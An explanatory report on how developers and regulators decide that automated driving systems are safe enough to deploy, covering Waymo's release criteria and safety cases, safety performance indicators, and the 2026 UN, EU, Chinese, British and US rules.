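On a test track, a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, which covered two skills. The researchers meant only to show that the method works with real cars. Ten passes are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 26% in such cases. Liu and colleagues set a strict pass mark for the skills, with no collisions allowed, but set no maximum crash rate.

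## How developers and regulators decide that a system may drive

The Michigan group's tests can estimate how often Autoware crashes, but someone must still decide what crash rate is acceptable on a public road. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that participants struggled to define when an automated driving system is "safe enough". One participant already used structured safety arguments but still found that the acceptable level of safety depended partly on ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) reports that the industry has no consensus on how to justify a deployment. Waymo has published its own method, but not the numbers it uses.

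### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's standard for a release is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the safety standards that leaves open how much risk is unreasonable. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, described the company's testing methods. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, built on them to set out twelve criteria for approving a release:

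| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a set level of risk |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
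| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could badly injure someone |
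| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | New problems in cars already on the road |

Favarò and colleagues argue that developers need not choose between aggregate measures and judgements of single events, and their list of criteria includes both. To apply the criterion on traffic rules, engineers first interpret each rule and turn it into testable requirements. They then set minimum scores for groups of test scenarios. For the rules they consider most important, they also set a target for violations per mile or success per encounter, like the limit discussed earlier for stopped school buses.

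Waymo treats written requirements somewhat differently from how ISO 26262 does. If the software fails the check for a requirement, Waymo assesses how much risk the failure creates. It tracks any failure with a risk above "very low" and sets a deadline, but the failure does not automatically stop the release.

### Testing against a reference driver

In collision avoidance testing, another road user creates a conflict and the software has to respond. Waymo compares the outcome with that of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), its model of an alert, sober driver.

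The result can depend on the assumptions about the reference driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s². To stop in time, a driver must start braking within 0.93 seconds. An ADS that hits the pedestrian at 10 km/h does worse than a reference driver who responds in 0.8 seconds and avoids the pedestrian, but better than one who responds in 1 second and hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h.

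Waymo grades scenarios in groups. Each scenario counts for the ADS, against it or neither way, depending on whether there is a collision and how likely it is to injure someone. Suppose that in 200 cut-ins the ADS avoids 12 collisions that the reference driver would have had, but has 4 that the reference driver would have avoided. The group's score would be favourable, even though an attentive person would have prevented those 4 collisions and they may share a cause. The score would not show this, but Waymo's separate reviews of severe situations and bugs might.

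Myers and Saigol rejected using a reference driver for official tests because the regulator would have to build it. In Waymo's process, the company that makes the ADS also chooses the reference driver that the ADS must match. Waymo has published papers on its reference driver model, so outsiders can at least criticise it.

### Who approves a release

Each of the twelve methods has an owner, who recommends targets before the review and then reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. Waymo's Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision.

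Favarò and colleagues write that it isn't currently possible to add up such different risks into one number, so the board weighs the results by judgement. No criterion is formally mandatory, and a release that misses one target may still go ahead, but single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This flexibility is sensible when some measures are newer and less reliable than others. It also means that the board settles trade-offs in a meeting, such as how many stranded cars are worth one avoided collision, whereas a weighted score would make them public.

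The board also decides how to introduce the release. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, update the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage, or allow more miles in some cities than in others. Suppose testing cannot rule out a rate as high as 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the board caps the new software at 2 million miles in its first month, the expected number of such crashes is at most 0.2. At 16 million miles, it would be up to 1.6. The cap limits the harm a bad release can do before anyone notices, but it doesn't change the risk per mile for passengers in the first cars.

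Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo assesses before a release, but not what results would block it. The software behind the school-bus recall came out a few months after the guidelines and presumably went through this review. Monitoring on the road, which the twelfth criterion covers, later revealed the fault.

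### The argument in a safety case

A safety case should let somebody outside the development team follow the reasoning behind a release. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes a safety case as claims about the system, evidence, and an explanation of how the evidence supports the claims. Engineers divide each claim into smaller ones until they have direct evidence for each.

For the left turn discussed earlier, the main claim might be that the car turns across traffic with acceptably low risk in a particular city. One supporting claim could be that perception reports oncoming vehicles by the time they are 100 metres away in all but 1 of 10,000 encounters, with track tests and driving logs as evidence. A second could be that the planner never accepts too short a gap when perception is right, supported by simulation or a proof. A third could be that oncoming drivers almost never exceed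 80 km/h, supported by roadside speed measurements. This third claim is part of Jackson's E. Without a safety case, it might appear only in the planner's settings, where no reviewer would think to question it.

In its safety case, Waymo argues more generally that each release will be acceptably safe if staff apply the methods and the approval process properly. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) introduced the approach, and the 2025 guidelines explain how it relates to individual releases. The approach suits software that changes often, because nobody has to write a new argument for every version. But accepting the case means trusting that the process will work for software that doesn't exist yet. To reduce confirmation bias, a team separate from the owners of the methods writes the case and another independent reviewer checks it, though all of them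 work within the company.

A safety case can also be well organised and wrong. The people who write it choose its claims, and if they forget that roads flood, nothing in the document will show that flooding was left out.

### Safety performance indicators

Even a sound safety case can become outdated as traffic and software change. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* therefore includes an argument for maintenance, in which developers keep collecting evidence that incidents on the road do not violate the acceptance criteria. UL 4600 provides a way to do this through safety performance indicators, which developers attach to the claims in their safety case, though the standard sets no pass mark for driving. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false.

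A developer could check the claim that perception misses at most 1 oncoming vehicle in 10,000 by counting misses across the fleet. The software would count a miss whenever the car first reported a vehicle at 60 metres that it should have reported at 100. If the fleet meets 50,000 oncoming vehicles a week, the developer should expect no more than about five misses. If the claim were true, fifteen or more would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 4,000. After such a week, the developer would have to find out what had changed, even if nobody had been hurt.

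An indicator used this way avoids the main difficulty with using close approaches to predict crashes. It tests the claim about detection directly, so the developer doesn't need to know what fraction of late detections end in a collision. But it tests only claims that somebody has written down.

The European Commission is studying indicators that could work for many manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises research the Commission presented in October 2026. The study used recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When the researchers compared a crash with a stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead correctly indicated that the crash was more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. Despite these good results, nearly every alarm based on either indicator would be false, because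 normal driving is so much more common than crashing. Such indicators are better for comparing one month with another than for judging a single drive.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

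Regulation No. 185 should take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations' (2026) notice of 30 July gave governments six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The separate global regulation has no legal effect in a country until that country adopts it into national law.

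One of the drafting group's leaders explained in March that both texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, and auditors must check it regularly. Manufacturers must also record safety-related data in each vehicle and report serious events to the authorities.

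The texts contain rules about driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the draft's requirement that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". This is worded as a specification, but no authority can test it in every situation. According to Sidley, the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Approval therefore depends mainly on the manufacturer's argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. The authority can respond by demanding audits, demonstrations or further tests.

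An ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules don't define this driver in numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the phrase as a general concept. Under this guidance, manufacturers may use a model of a reference driver, judge the car's behaviour in some other way, or combine approaches, with no presumption that any of these is better. In the pedestrian example above, one manufacturer could choose a reference driver who responds in 0.8 seconds and another one who takes a second. The same ADS would fail the first comparison and pass the second, and the authority would have to decide whether each choice was reasonable.

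Some definitions are also unsettled. In May, the experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to return to the question in July.

A second phase of work is under way. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to work out why a single network caused an accident. Britain has suggested considering rules for what a car should do when expected remote help does not arrive. Such a rule would have been relevant during San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo cars stood at junctions because remote assistants answered late.

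### A death rate in a European footnote

In 2022 the EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles, which Elli and Weast had criticised in draft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives the example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours.

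The EU's example is stricter at higher speeds. At an average of 25 mph, 10 million hours is 250 million miles. The American death rate used earlier would give 2.7 deaths over that distance, so the EU's example is nearly three times as strict. At 60 mph, the distance is 600 million miles and the American rate gives 6.5 deaths. A criterion per hour therefore requires a motorway coach to have a lower risk per mile than a slow city shuttle.

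No manufacturer could measure such a rate before approval. A fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show it with 95% confidence. The EU has limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles in service for 4,000 hours a year each would take five years to accumulate those hours. The rate is more useful as the starting point for a failure budget like BMW's.

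The footnote also allows other metrics if the manufacturer can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* criticizes the regulation for not making clear how manufacturers should deal in practice with anything beyond accident statistics.

Other parts of the regulation are much more exact. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle with standing passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² and its jerk within 5 m/s³, although it may exceed both in an emergency. An inspector can check this from a recording of a single ride. The regulation also forbids software from weighing people's lives by their personal characteristics or putting occupants' lives ahead of those of people outside. Both prohibitions are clear but would be hard to check in an end-to-end network, which has no line of code that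 assigns such weights.

### Automated parking

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed EU rules for cars that park themselves. It limits them to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. Testers place an object behind a bend, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers that meet the requirements should eventually be able to sell such cars in unlimited numbers.

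This is close to a traditional specification, and the narrow ODD makes it possible. A car moving at walking pace in a car park can nearly always stop in time, so a ban on collisions is reasonable there but would not be on a city street.

However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in several of the tests. The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Read literally, this definition doesn't require a test with an object as small as a crawling toddler if the car can't detect one. An authority could refuse to accept this, because it sets the pass/fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

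### China, Britain and the United States

China's mandatory standard takes effect in July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said in January that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer should therefore be able to reuse much of its safety case for the UN rules in China, but will have to meet further requirements there.

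Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which is still in draft. The principles must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Parliament has thus accepted in principle that automated vehicles will sometimes break traffic rules, but has not said how often they may do so.

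Advisers to the British government had already recommended relying on safety cases. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), on low-speed automated vehicles, advised against prescriptive approval because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of assurance existed. It proposed that companies submit safety case reports for the regulator to examine.

In the United States, an ADS does not need federal approval before it drives. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective, and none yet covers how an ADS should drive. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft, including any conflicts with American standards (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into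 its own regulations.

NHTSA is instead considering more specific requirements, through the competency tests that Claims Journal reported in July 2026. A test of whether a car stops for a school bus could be more objective than a comparison with an imaginary careful driver. On 31 July, NHTSA also invited comments on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and remote assistance. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so the guidance is unlikely to be complete before then.

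| Rules | Who decides before the car drives | How specific the rules are about driving |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority | General duties, with no required crash rate |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Approval authority | An example of an acceptable death rate and some exact limits |
| EU, automated parking | Approval authority | A speed limit and listed tests, with pass marks set by the authority |
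| China | The government | More detailed than the UN draft |
| Britain | The government | A careful and competent driver as the standard, with principles still in draft |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer | No standard for ADS driving behaviour yet |

### Room for new designs

Flexible rules have support among officials as well as manufacturers. *Comments on Proposed UN Global Technical Regulation for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. The UN draft took about ten years to finish, according to Sidley. If its drafters had begun by requiring a separate perception module that outputs a list of detected objects, they would now have to exclude end-to-end systems or rewrite the rule.

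A general duty to control risk also covers situations that the regulator never imagined. If a fleet gets stuck in floodwater, its manufacturer can't defend itself by pointing out that the regulation doesn't mention floods. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which a manufacturer could pass while ignoring everything else. But the duty doesn't make the manufacturer better at foreseeing floods, so much of the benefit comes after the first incidents, through monitoring and reporting.

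Critics mostly accept the need for a safety case but object to letting the company judge its own. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, argued that a comparison with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asked for independent checks. It also wanted companies to report their mileage, whether the car had left its operational design domain (ODD), and whether remote assistants were involved, because crash counts alone are not enough to assess safety.

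These objections are strongest in the United States, where no authority has to approve the safety case in advance. Under the UN and EU rules, an official can refuse approval, which gives the manufacturer a reason to share its evidence. The official still has to find the weak points in an argument written by people who know the system far better. Without published targets, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether two authorities apply the same standard.

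### Enforcement after a single incident

A standard based on overall risk makes it hard for a regulator to act on a single dangerous mistake by a car. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal that the engineering association SAE made in May for the guidance on the UN rules. Under the proposal, a problem with the car's performance would be an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was. If a car passed one stopped school bus and nobody was hurt, the authority could not call the risk unreasonable without data, held by the company, on how many such buses the fleet had encountered.

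The authority could still rely on traffic law, which the UN rules require an ADS to obey. A US case also suggests that a regulator can act without a numerical limit, since NHTSA used its general powers over safety defects to investigate Waymo's school-bus violations. But those violations involved a clear rule, whereas no law gives a number for the caution at issue in the Santa Monica crash.

Safety performance indicators could help regulators if manufacturers had to submit their thresholds before release. If a company had stated in advance that its cars would pass no more than 1 stopped bus in 1,000, the regulator could restrict the fleet once it clearly exceeded that rate, without first having to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The company would still propose the threshold, but it could not quietly choose a more lenient one after seeing the results.
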